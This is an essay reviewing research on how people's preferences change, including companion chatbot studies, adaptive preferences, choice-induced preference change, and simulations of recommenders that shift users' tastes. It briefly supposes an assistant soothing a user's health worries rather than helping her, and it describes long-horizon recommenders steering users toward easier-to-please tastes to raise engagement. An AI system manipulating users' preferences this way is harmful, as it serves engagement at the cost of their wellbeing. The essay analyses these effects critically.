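In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) came closer to the design of the gym and social media experiments by checking what people did after the payments stopped. They assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

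Only 22 per cent of the Replika group had continued with the activity, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game group. This counts against the idea that every companion chatbot quickly builds a strong habit stock. It does not show that word games are more addictive, because some participants may already have played the popular games chosen for the study. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three.

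People can also become more attached to chatbots without becoming more dependent on them. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues in which 149 people either used general chatbots for social and emotional conversations or carried on as usual. Attachment rose among those told to use the chatbots, but dependence did not. This pattern is closer to an ordinary habit or fondness than to a loss of control.

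A larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately among 981 people over four weeks. According to Guingrich and Graziano, people who spent longer with the chatbot were slightly lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so loneliness may just as easily have caused longer use as resulted from it. The correlation is also not evidence for any one model of addiction over another.

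*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed existing users of Character.AI, a companion app, for about a year. Of the 1,182 users in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and about a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being, but the study had no randomised comparison. The users who quit might be Becker and Murphy's planners, who leave once the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, or the novelty might have worn off. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether the users who stayed had also meant to leave.

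## Do people come to prefer what they can get?

Habit and addiction models link people's tastes to what they have consumed. Tastes can also respond to what people cannot have. Someone whose feed stops offering long articles may lose interest in them, and may then sincerely say that the feed suits them. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what the person can get.

### Sour grapes

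In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster takes his standard example of adaptive preference from a fable. A fox cannot reach some grapes, so it decides that they are sour and that it doesn't want them. Elster calls a change like this adaptive only if the lack of the option causes it and the person does not intend it. People can also come to terms with a limit in other ways.

Suppose an injury stops a runner from running, and a year later the runner prefers swimming. If the runner has come to like running less without noticing why, that is sour grapes. If the runner has deliberately worked at enjoying swimming, as a Stoic might, Elster would call it character planning. If the runner had never swum before and discovered that it is more fun, that is learning. Elster thought that character planning usually leads people to value what they have more highly, while sour grapes leads them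 to devalue what they lack.

He also proposed testing whether the preference reverses once the injury heals. A runner who has learned something about swimming should still prefer it, while one whose preference merely adapted to the injury should go back to preferring running. A designer could apply the same test to an AI system by restoring an option that the system had hidden and checking whether users want it again. But the test can give a false answer because habits also outlast their causes, so a user may ignore the restored option out of habit without having learned anything about it.

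The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried that adaptation distorts measures of welfare. People who have lived with poverty or oppression for a long time may stop wanting what seems impossible, so they might report little dissatisfaction in a survey. Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only a few per cent of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The widows may have wanted good health as much as anyone but had a lower standard for what counted as good health, in which case their beliefs had adapted rather than their preferences. Either way, their answers were a poor guide to their condition. Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge lives partly by what people are able to do, such as read, work or move about safely.

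Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Most people's ambitions have adjusted to their talents and circumstances, and someone who gives up on a concert career and comes to love teaching the piano has not obviously made a mistake. Bruckner proposed using people's own appraisals of their preferences to separate the good cases from the bad. But those appraisals may have adapted too. A woman who has come to believe she deserves less than her brother may sincerely endorse her low expectations. Nussbaum's approach avoids this problem, but it requires somebody else to decide what a good life must include.

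Bruckner and Nussbaum might disagree about Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her health instead of helping her eat well. By Bruckner's standard, her contentment could count in the assistant's favor, provided she would still endorse it after learning how the assistant produced it. But her declining health would count against the assistant by Nussbaum's standard, whatever Alice said.

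### Rating, choosing and rating again

Because experimenters can't reproduce a lifetime of deprivation, psychologists have studied a much milder effect related to adaptation, in which people come to like an option more because they chose it and the alternative less because they gave it up.

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one, which psychologists call spreading. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the rejected appliance's good points and the chosen one's flaws clash with the decision, and people relieve the resulting discomfort by changing how much they like each appliance. Dozens of experiments repeated Brehm's result over the next half-century.

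Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the procedure would produce spreading even if nobody's tastes changed. A small example shows why. Suppose that two posters, A and B, are each equally likely to be worth 4 or 6 to a participant, and that these values never change. Each rating is either one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances. The participant rates both posters 5. Each 5 could be a 4 rated too high or a 6 rated too low, so four combinations of true values are equally likely. The participant then chooses the poster with the higher true value, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. The second ratings contain new errors, which average out to zero.

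| True value of A | True value of B | Chosen poster, average second rating | Rejected poster, average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The chosen poster's average rating rises from 5 to 5.5, and the rejected one's falls from 5 to 4.5. An experimenter would report one point of spreading, although the choice only revealed which poster the participant already preferred.

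Control groups did not solve the problem. Researchers usually dropped the roughly one-quarter of participants who chose the item they had first rated lower. They could not drop the equivalent people from a control group that made no choice, so the two groups were no longer comparable.

The same mistake affects experiments that measure a second choice instead of a second rating. Egan, Santos and Bloom offered four-year-olds stickers that the children seemed to like equally. After choosing sticker A over sticker B, the children chose B over a third sticker, C, only 37 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for children who had made no first choice. This difference does not show that rejecting B made it less attractive, because fixed tastes would produce a similar one. Three stickers can be ranked in six orders. Three of those orders put A above B, and only one of those three puts B above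 C. Children with fixed tastes who prefer A to B should therefore choose B over C about a third of the time, which is close to 37 per cent.

Chen and Risen presented their argument as a theorem, but it was too broad. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi gave a counterexample in which the ratings of the two items move closer together while tastes stay fixed. The same can happen in the poster example. If the participant first rates one poster 7 and the other 3, their true values must be 6 and 4. The participant chooses the first poster, the second ratings average 6 and 4, and the gap shrinks from four points to two.

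The theorem does hold when the first ratings are equal. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the design is flawed, but they infer from the consistently positive results of the old experiments that the effect was probably real. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because most of those experiments offered people items with similar ratings, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi's own simulations also produce positive spreading for such items.

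### What remains after the correction

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design, and half chose after it. The choice cannot have caused any spreading in the second group, because those students had finished both rankings before they chose.

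| Average spreading, in places | Choice before the second ranking | Choice after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 students, who made 12 choices and received one of the chosen posters | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 students, who expected to receive the poster they chose | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, about four-fifths of the apparent effect was present without any choice, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In the second, where the choice mattered more, about half of the effect was present without any choice, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

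Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found that the flaw could also produce a more specific pattern predicted by dissonance theory. In their simulations, participants with fixed tastes still rated chosen and rejected options further apart after choosing, and this spreading was greater after hard choices than after easy ones. Psychologists had long treated that difference as a sign of dissonance.

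Sharot and colleagues removed the flaw by making the choice uninformative. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that appeared for two thousandths of a second. In fact they saw strings of nonsense letters, so their choices could not reveal what they liked. Participants still came to like the destinations they thought they had chosen, but showed no such change when a computer chose for them.

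Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of several experiments, have estimated how much of the effect remains in corrected studies. Both report Cohen's d, which expresses the size of an effect in standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama combined only four corrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43, with 2,191 participants.

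| Evidence | Studies | Effect size, d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older meta-analysis, no correction | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Izuma and Murayama, corrected | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Enisman and colleagues, corrected | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

Enisman and colleagues found no sign that missing negative results explain their figure. Results still vary between experiments, and *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports one that asked participants to compare the items directly and found no change. On balance, choosing between items seems to change how much people like them, by about two-thirds as much as psychologists used to think. How long the change lasts is much less certain. Sharot and colleagues tested people again after three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that Sharot's team did not report a significant difference from the control condition at that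 point.

All these participants chose something, or thought they did, whereas Elster's fox did not choose to go without the grapes. In experiments closer to the fox's situation, Kurt Munz, Adam Greenberg and Vicki Morwitz assigned people an outcome. Costa, in *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get*, describes seven of these experiments with more than 2,500 participants. In one, people rated the features of hotels and two weeks later imagined that their employer had booked one of them. They then rated that hotel's drawbacks as less important than before. People also became more favourable towards dull tasks and charities that a computer or a coin toss had picked.

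Whether people came to like an outcome depended on whether they accepted it as settled. A final decision had more effect than a provisional one, and a process that people considered fair could substitute for choosing the outcome themselves. When the researchers promised participants a free choice of gift and then refused it, they did not come to like what they got. An AI system that openly blocks an option may therefore leave the user wanting it, but the user may not want it if the system never mentions it or presents its absence as unavoidable.

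### Choosing a worldview

Dissonance theory describes what happens after a decision but gives no equation that a planner could use. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) supplies one. In its model, people choose worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences, partly for the satisfaction they expect from them.

The simplest version has two worldviews and two actions. A person's outlook is a number α between 0 and 1, the weight the person puts on the first worldview. The person rates an action x at

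U(α, x) = αu₁(x) + (1 − α)u₂(x)

where u₁ and u₂ are the ratings under each pure worldview. Let z(α) be the action that someone with outlook α likes best. In each period the person picks an outlook α′ for the next one. Leaving aside effects on later periods, the person maximises

(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′))

Both terms measure the value of the action the person will take after changing outlook. The first uses the future self's outlook, and the second uses the present self's. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. Bernheim and colleagues call λ mindset flexibility, although a higher λ means a less flexible person. In DR-MDP terms, a person with λ = 0 evaluates their own life by real-time reward, and a person with λ = 1 evaluates it by initial reward.

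Suppose someone can take a demanding job or a quiet one, and can be ambitious or easygoing.

| Rating of each job | Demanding job | Quiet job |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious worldview | 10 | 4 |
| Easygoing worldview | 2 | 12 |

An ambitious person who stays ambitious takes the demanding job and scores 10. If they became easygoing, they would take the quiet job, which their future self would rate at 12 but their present self rates at 4. With a weight of λ on the present self's rating, becoming easygoing scores 12(1 − λ) + 4λ, or 12 − 8λ. The person therefore becomes easygoing if λ is below 0.25. If λ is above 0.25, they stay ambitious, even though they know they would be happier as an easygoing person.

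Now suppose that λ is 0.9 and that the demanding job is unavailable for K periods. The person has to take the quiet job in the meantime, and the present self rates it at 4 whatever outlook the person adopts. Becoming easygoing scores 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.8 a period, against 4 for staying ambitious. But an easygoing person will not want the demanding job when it returns, and the ambitious self counts that as a loss. If each period matters 0.9 times as much as the one before, and we consider only the two pure worldviews, changing outlook is better when

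4.8 > 4 + 6 × 0.9ᴷ

This holds when K is 20 or more. A person who expects the job to return after 20 periods gives up the ambition at once and never takes it back, while someone who expects it to return after 19 keeps the ambition in full.

Bernheim and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If neither worldview makes a person happier under both actions, a sufficiently long ban on one action makes anyone with λ below 1 adopt the worldview that favours the other, and they keep it after the ban ends. A tax or subsidy that holds the person to one action for as long has the same effect. If nobody knows when the ban will end, the person can change worldview in steps, and can then return to the old one if the ban ends early but not if it ends late.

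These preferences fail Elster's test because they persist when the option returns, even though the person has learned nothing about either job. They also resemble character planning more than sour grapes, since the person foresees the change and chooses it. However, the equations do not require the person to be aware of doing so.

The theory also predicts, less plausibly, that people eventually adopt a worldview that would make them happier whatever they do. This holds however inflexible they are, as long as λ is below 1. But many people stay angry about injustice or disappointed in a career for decades, when a more resigned outlook would be more comfortable. Bernheim and colleagues could answer that a resigned outlook is not available to everyone, but that would require explaining which outlooks are available.

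Heifetz and Minelli (2014), in *Aspiration Traps*, assume less foresight. They study decisions that people rarely repeat, such as where to live or what to study, and argue that people cannot fully foresee how these decisions will change their attitudes and beliefs. Their model requires only that people not regret a decision once their preferences and beliefs have adjusted to it. Several outcomes can meet this condition for the same person, including some that are plainly worse than others. A person's lack of regret is therefore weak evidence that an adviser steered them well.

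The laboratory evidence supports these theories only loosely. People can come to like something more after choosing or accepting it, as the theory of chosen preferences implies. But a planner would need to know a person's λ and whether the person anticipated the change, and researchers can't infer either from a poster rising one place in a ranking.

### A recommender whose users adapt to their feed

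Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a version of this theory in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, two years before the DR-MDP paper. They wanted to know whether a designer could forecast, before launching a recommender, how it would change users' preferences. Nobody can directly observe real people's preferences to check such a forecast, so they simulated users who choose their preferences roughly as Bernheim and colleagues describe.

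Every item and every user's taste is a direction on a circle. The value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an opposite. The recommender decides the mix of items in the feed. The user then picks an item with a probability proportional to

(the item's share of the feed) × exp(β × the item's value)

where a higher β means that the user more reliably picks what they like.

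Seeing a feed also changes what the user expects. The user assumes that later feeds will look like the commonest items in this one, and then tends to adopt tastes that would make such feeds rewarding. If u is the user's present taste and u′ a candidate for the next one, the value of adopting u′ is the expected value of

λ × (value of the next item under u) + (1 − λ) × (value of the next item under u′)

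Carroll and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Like Bernheim and colleagues, they call λ flexibility, but it is the weight on present tastes, so these users are fairly rigid. In their printed formula, the next item comes from the expected feed alone, so the first term would be the same for every candidate u′ and could not limit how much the user's tastes change. The trade-off they describe works only if a user's new taste also affects which item the user picks.

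The recommender can use this behaviour by offering a narrower range of items. If it fills the feed with one kind of item, users come to expect that kind and, like the fox, shift their tastes towards what they think they can get.

The simulation also gives the recommender an incentive to do so. Users begin with tastes near 130 degrees. Their β has two peaks, 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees, so users at 270 degrees choose much more predictably and are easier to please. With a random feed, users drift mostly towards the peak at 80 degrees. Moving them to 270 degrees raises engagement, but an item that perfectly suits a user there is worth cos 140°, or −0.77, to a user at 130 degrees.

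Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one. They scored the items users picked against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for natural change. They also trained penalised versions of both systems, which maximised the sum of the three scores instead of engagement alone.

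| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning further ahead raised engagement by almost a third but eliminated the feed's value as judged by the users' original standards. The myopic system pushed users less far in the same direction, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

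The penalty reversed the result but moderately reduced engagement. The penalised long-horizon system beat the others on the sum of the three scores, which is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that sum. It also scored higher under users' initial tastes than under their present ones, so a user who was happy with how their tastes had changed might find its feed stale.

These results rely on the true rule for how users change, which a real company would not have. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the rule from records. They generated 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, containing feeds and choices but no preferences, then trained the network on 7,500 of them and kept the rest for testing. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and an assumed choice rule uses that estimate to predict which item the user will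 pick. Training adjusts the network to make the predicted picks match the recorded ones. To forecast a new recommender's effect, a designer lets it choose a feed, samples the user's pick from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats.

The network estimated tastes at the next step almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule, and it did nearly as well when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. It ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon one, giving it a score of 1.28 under initial tastes when the true score was −0.08. Carroll and colleagues also trained a penalised and an unpenalised system only on users simulated by the network, then tested both on the true users. The penalised system scored 5.61 under initial tastes, compared with −1.24 for the unpenalised one.

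The training data made this easier than it might be in practice. Half of the histories came from a recommender that showed an even mix of items 80 per cent of the time, much like the random feed used as the baseline. A platform that had always optimised its feeds for engagement would have few such histories.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will contain that incentive. The experiment therefore shows what such a system can do when some tastes are easier to satisfy than others and users adapt to their feeds, but not how often both conditions hold.

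Mihaela Curmei and colleagues, who proposed their own models of preference change for recommenders in 2022, objected that the paper took its user model from economics without arguing that the theory fits recommender systems. The objection is strong. Bernheim and colleagues wrote about outlooks that shape how people judge their experiences, whereas the simulated users revise their tastes after every item. In the corrected free-choice experiments, ratings moved by a fraction of a standard deviation, while the long-horizon recommender drove simulated users' tastes more than 90 degrees from their original ones. No experiment in this literature has tested whether real people adjust their tastes to the feed they expect to see next.

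## What do exposure, reward and boredom do to liking?

People's tastes can also change without their expecting or deciding it. Someone who hears a song in shops every day may start to like it and later get sick of it. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three effects from psychology into rules for simulated users of a recommender system. Mere exposure is the tendency to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly. Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat actions that bring rewards and avoid those that bring punishments. Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction towards a baseline after a change.

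In these models, a list of numbers v describes each item, for instance how much sport and music it contains. A matching list p describes the user's tastes. The user's rating of an item is p · v, the sum of the products of matching entries, plus random noise. Each rule gives the change in p after the system shows the user an item.

For mere exposure, the rule is

new p = p + γ(v − p)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows, however much or little the user likes it. Suppose a user's tastes are 0 for sport and 0.8 for music, and the system shows ten items of pure sport (1 for sport, 0 for music). If γ is 0.1, the user's tastes become 0.65 for sport and 0.28 for music. The user has gained an interest in sport but lost most of an interest in music, because this rule cannot add one taste without weakening others.

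For operant conditioning, what matters is surprise:

surprise = arctan(current rating − expected rating)

The expected rating is a weighted average of past ratings in which recent ones count more. The arctan function limits the effect of very large surprises. Curmei and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, but their explanation requires this order. After a good surprise, tastes move towards the item:

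new p = p + γ × |surprise| × (v − p)

After a bad surprise, −v replaces v, so tastes move towards the item's opposite. Disappointment therefore changes tastes more than delight does. Suppose a user rates an item at 0.6, on a scale where a perfect match is 1, and γ is 0.1. The rating rises by about 0.008 if the user expected 0.4, but falls by about 0.032 if they expected 0.8. The fall is four times as large because the user's tastes are four times as far from the item's opposite as from the item.

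Hedonic adaptation pulls tastes back to a fixed baseline p̄:

new p = p + γ(p̄ − p)

The item does not appear in this rule, so tastes return to the baseline at the same speed whatever the system shows.

### What the simulated users did

Curmei and colleagues simulated 1,000 items and users with two-dimensional tastes. The recommender estimated each user's tastes from ratings. One version repeated a single item, and a "greedy" version always chose the item with the highest predicted rating. A "softmax" version chose at random but favoured items with higher predicted ratings, and a setting, β, controlled how strongly it favoured them.

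| Rule | Repeated item or greedy choice | Softmax choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Tastes settle on one item | Tastes travel around the whole range of items |
| Operant conditioning | Liking rises, collapses and rises again | Similar swings, usually less extreme |
| Hedonic adaptation | Tastes return to the baseline | Tastes return to the baseline |

The swings under conditioning begin when a greedy recommender finds something the user likes more than expected. Each good surprise increases the user's liking, so the recommender picks the item again. Eventually the user's expectations rise to match, and the surprise disappears. A little noise then causes a small disappointment, which lowers the next rating, and the lower rating disappoints the user again. Liking falls almost to zero, and the user stays bored until expectations have dropped far enough for something else to be a good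 surprise.

Combining hedonic adaptation with exposure limits how far tastes move, though possibly not by much. If a system shows one item forever, tastes settle where the pull toward the item balances the pull back to the baseline. With an exposure rate of 0.1 and a baseline rate of 0.01, the values in the separate simulations, tastes settle 91 per cent of the way from the baseline to the item. Once the system stops showing the item, the user's tastes take about 69 steps to return halfway to the baseline.

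The most worrying result is that, for users who follow the exposure rule, a "persistent" recommender beats softmax on both engagement (the average rating) and diversity (how evenly consumption spreads over the items). The persistent recommender works like softmax but shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. If tastes start to drift from rock towards jazz, it offers more jazz and nothing that would pull the user back towards rock. For users with fixed tastes, it does worse than softmax, which achieves the best possible trade-off between engagement and diversity.

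It can do this because it gets variety by changing the user's tastes. Each recommendation can stay close to what the user currently likes, while those likes shift over time across many kinds of item. Curmei and colleagues regard this deliberate steering as undesirable, but a company that tracked only engagement and diversity would see its metrics improve. The example depends on the exposure rule, which they did not test on data from real users.

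### How much does repetition increase liking?

Exposure has the most relevant evidence of the three effects. For *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*, Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013) invented plausible products that nobody could have seen before. According to Curmei and colleagues, each extra showing raised a product's attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the experimenters drew attention to the products' appearance.

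We can roughly convert these gains into values of γ. If a person's liking for a product starts at 4 and the maximum is 7, a gain of 0.2 covers about 7 per cent of the distance and a gain of 0.03 covers 1 per cent. The simulations used 10 per cent. Ten showings at that rate move a user 65 per cent of the way to an item, compared with about 10 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent.

The gains in this experiment rose in a straight line, but *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) found that liking rises with repetition and then falls. It combined 268 curves from 81 articles, and the pattern held for all kinds of visual material but not for sounds. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on fictitious news and voting, notes that about ten presentations reliably increase liking, and that the effect can reverse for some kinds of material, especially after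 30 or more. An older explanation is that people first grow comfortable with something new and later become bored with it. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* adds that boredom may come sooner with simple things because people learn them faster.

None of the three rules produces this curve. Under the exposure rule, liking for a repeated item rises towards a ceiling and stays there. The conditioning rule produces boredom only when an item falls short of expectations. Under this rule, a user would never get bored of a clip that exactly met their expectations.

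Some common features of a feed may also weaken the effect of repeated exposure on liking. In *When twice is better than once*, repetition increased liking only if other items came in between. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, liking tends to rise when people see something several times and rate it later, but to fall when they rate it at every showing. Feed users are closer to the second group, since they decide each time whether to keep watching. In *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive*, people's emotional reactions to images weakened over ten repetitions, and did so faster for pleasant images than for unpleasant ones. A study of faces described in The Psychologist, a British psychology magazine, found no exposure effect at all, perhaps because participants were reluctant to say they disliked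 someone on looks alone.

How much people like an item also depends on how often they see other items. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated these characters at 0.77 when other characters appeared three times, but at −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. The comparison is only suggestive because it spans different experiments. Mrkva and Van Boven then varied absolute and relative frequency separately, and found that people liked images more when they saw them more often than the others in the set. The absolute number of showings had no significant effect. If this holds for feeds, a recommender changes liking through an item's share of what the user sees, whereas under the exposure rule the effect of a showing doesn't depend on the rest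 of the feed.

### Why the formula matters more than the name

Many formulas could represent the idea that people come to like what they see. In a 2019 model by Ray Jiang and colleagues, repeated recommendations can increase a user's interest in one type of content without limit, which Curmei and colleagues consider implausible. Their own rules keep interest bounded because each step moves tastes part of the way towards a fixed point, which is an item, its opposite or the baseline.

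Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule based on biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike:

new p = p + η(p · v)v, rescaled to length 1

Here η sets the speed of change. If a user rates an item at 0.5, their tastes move towards it. If they rate it at −0.5, their tastes move away by the same amount, and if they are indifferent, their tastes do not move. Dean and Morgenstern prove that when a system keeps showing one item, the user's tastes converge on the item if the user liked it at first, however slightly, and on its exact opposite if the user disliked it. Each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the user's tastes and the item (or its opposite) by 1 + η.

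The table compares their rule with three others when a single item is shown repeatedly to two users, whose ratings start at 0.2 and −0.2. The last rule is an invented inverted U that adds 0.04n − 0.001n² to the rating after n showings.

| Rule | From 0.2: after 10 showings | After 50 | From −0.2: after 10 showings | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fraction, γ = 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
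| Fixed step of 0.1 | 1.20 | 5.20 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| Biased assimilation, η = 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.00 | −0.47 | −1.00 |
| Inverted U | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.70 |

All four rules make the first user like the item more after ten showings, so an experiment that stopped there with mildly favourable people could hardly tell the rules apart. After 50 showings, the same user is fully converted, endlessly enthusiastic or tired of the item, depending on the rule. The user who starts at −0.2 can end up as a fan or an opponent.

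The two rules also disagree about varied feeds. Suppose a political moderate's feed has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing items, each at an angle of 60 degrees to the moderate's own views, so that the moderate rates both kinds at 0.5. Under the fixed-fraction rule, the moderate's views stay in the middle but become half as strong. Under biased assimilation, any slight lean to the left makes left-wing items more attractive and right-wing items less so, which increases the lean until the moderate rates left-wing items at about 0.87 and right-wing items at about −0.87. If the items were only 30 degrees to either side, the moderate would stay in the middle under both rules.

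The choice of formula also determines how hard the recommender's task appears. Under biased assimilation, a system rewarded for high ratings can pick any item the user slightly likes and repeat it, because the user will come to love it. The total reward it loses compared with a perfect match never exceeds a constant, however long it runs. When many users share a few items, their tastes converge on the items nearest to them, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. They therefore propose rewarding a system for keeping users' tastes where they started. Repeating the closest item fails by this standard, but a suitable random mix can succeed if the available items are varied enough and users become less sensitive to recommendations over time. Boredom would change these results, as Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge, because it makes people turn away from what they have seen too often.

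Evidence about disliked items counts against both the fixed-fraction and the biased-assimilation rules. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but left unpleasant and very pleasant ones unchanged. The fixed-fraction rule predicts the largest gains for the smells people like least, while biased assimilation predicts no change for neutral smells and growing dislike of unpleasant ones.

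Mrkva and Van Boven offer an explanation that combines parts of both. They found that frequent exposure makes people's judgments more positive and more extreme. These effects add up for things people like and work against each other for things they dislike. A rule with both effects would fit these results better than either formula alone, though results from smells and simple images may not apply to political videos.

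### Does reward make tastes swing?

Decades of animal experiments support operant conditioning. Curmei and colleagues give the example of a hungry rat that presses a button more and more often because the button releases food. They also cite a study in which many online shoppers followed incentives such as lower prices or faster delivery. These results show that rewards change behaviour, but a shopper who switches to a cheaper shop may not like it any better. Curmei and colleagues accept that treating a change in behaviour as a change in preferences is an extra assumption. They add that their expected rating is closer to theories of adaptation than to operant conditioning.

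They also know of no psychological evidence for the swings that their conditioning rule predicts. They suggest that a recommender might be a new kind of stimulus that psychologists have not studied, or that the rule might be wrong. The rule seems more likely to be wrong, because it moves a disappointed user towards the opposite of the item, and someone slightly let down by a football clip would hardly start wanting the opposite of football. This movement is also why liking collapses so steeply. If disappointment only weakened the taste, by moving it towards zero, the fall in the earlier example would be about 0.012 instead of 0.032. Ordinary boredom could also make people leave a type of content and return to it later, so a cycle in a platform's records would not show that surprise had caused it.

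### Does satisfaction return to where it started?

The classic evidence for hedonic adaptation comes from a small study. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with a comparison group of 22 people and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the comparison group and took less pleasure in everyday events. Many psychologists concluded that people return to a neutral level of happiness after almost anything.

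Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, re-examined the figures and found that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, a large difference by psychologists' usual standards. They also reviewed studies that followed the same people for years. In a German survey, people who married returned soon, on average, to their earlier level of satisfaction. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely, and divorce and layoffs also had lasting effects. Over 17 years, 24 per cent of the survey's respondents moved significantly away from their early level of happiness. The review also found that people who became severely disabled adapted very little over an average of seven years. The baseline therefore differs between people and can change, whereas p̄ is fixed.

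In a later and much larger lottery study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared people whose prizes differed only by chance. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign of fading over that period. The effect on happiness was less than half as large and not statistically significant. Some early excitement could have worn off before the fifth year, but the lasting gain in life satisfaction contradicts the idea that winners adapt fully.

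Life satisfaction is also a long way from liking a video. Closer to a recommender's concerns, Curmei and colleagues cite experiments with songs, paintings and stickers:

| What people rated | Fall in enjoyment, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| A song, between ten seconds in and one minute in | 15 |
| A painting, over three 15-second viewings | about 12 |
| A sticker on an everyday object, over three days | 4.5 |

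These large falls are evidence of satiation, in which people tire of something because they have had a lot of it. Under the hedonic adaptation rule, by contrast, old tastes return regardless of what the system shows. To test that rule, researchers would have to change people's tastes, remove the cause and see whether the old tastes came back. A decaying habit stock could produce the same return, so they would also need to check whether the old tastes came back faster than the habit stock would decay.

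### Fitting a curve to music listeners

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between borrowing a model of how users' preferences change from another field and learning one from data. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) did some of both in *Ex2Vec*. They work for Deezer, a music streaming service, and studied how people responded to newly released songs between August and December 2022, using records of about 52,000 users and 13,700 tracks.

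They counted a song as listened to if the user played more than 80 per cent of it. Users did this about 62 per cent of the time when they first encountered a song. For songs a user encountered between 17 and 50 times, the share rose with repetition and later fell. For songs encountered only 5 to 16 times, it fell from the start. The team had also found a steady decline in earlier work on classic rock, which many listeners already knew.

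These curves resemble the inverted U from the laboratory, although Montoya and colleagues did not find that shape for sounds. But nobody assigned the repetitions at random. People replay songs they are growing to like, so the rise may partly cause the repetition rather than result from it. If people tend to give up on a song after skipping it, skips will also cluster at the end of each sequence and exaggerate the fall.

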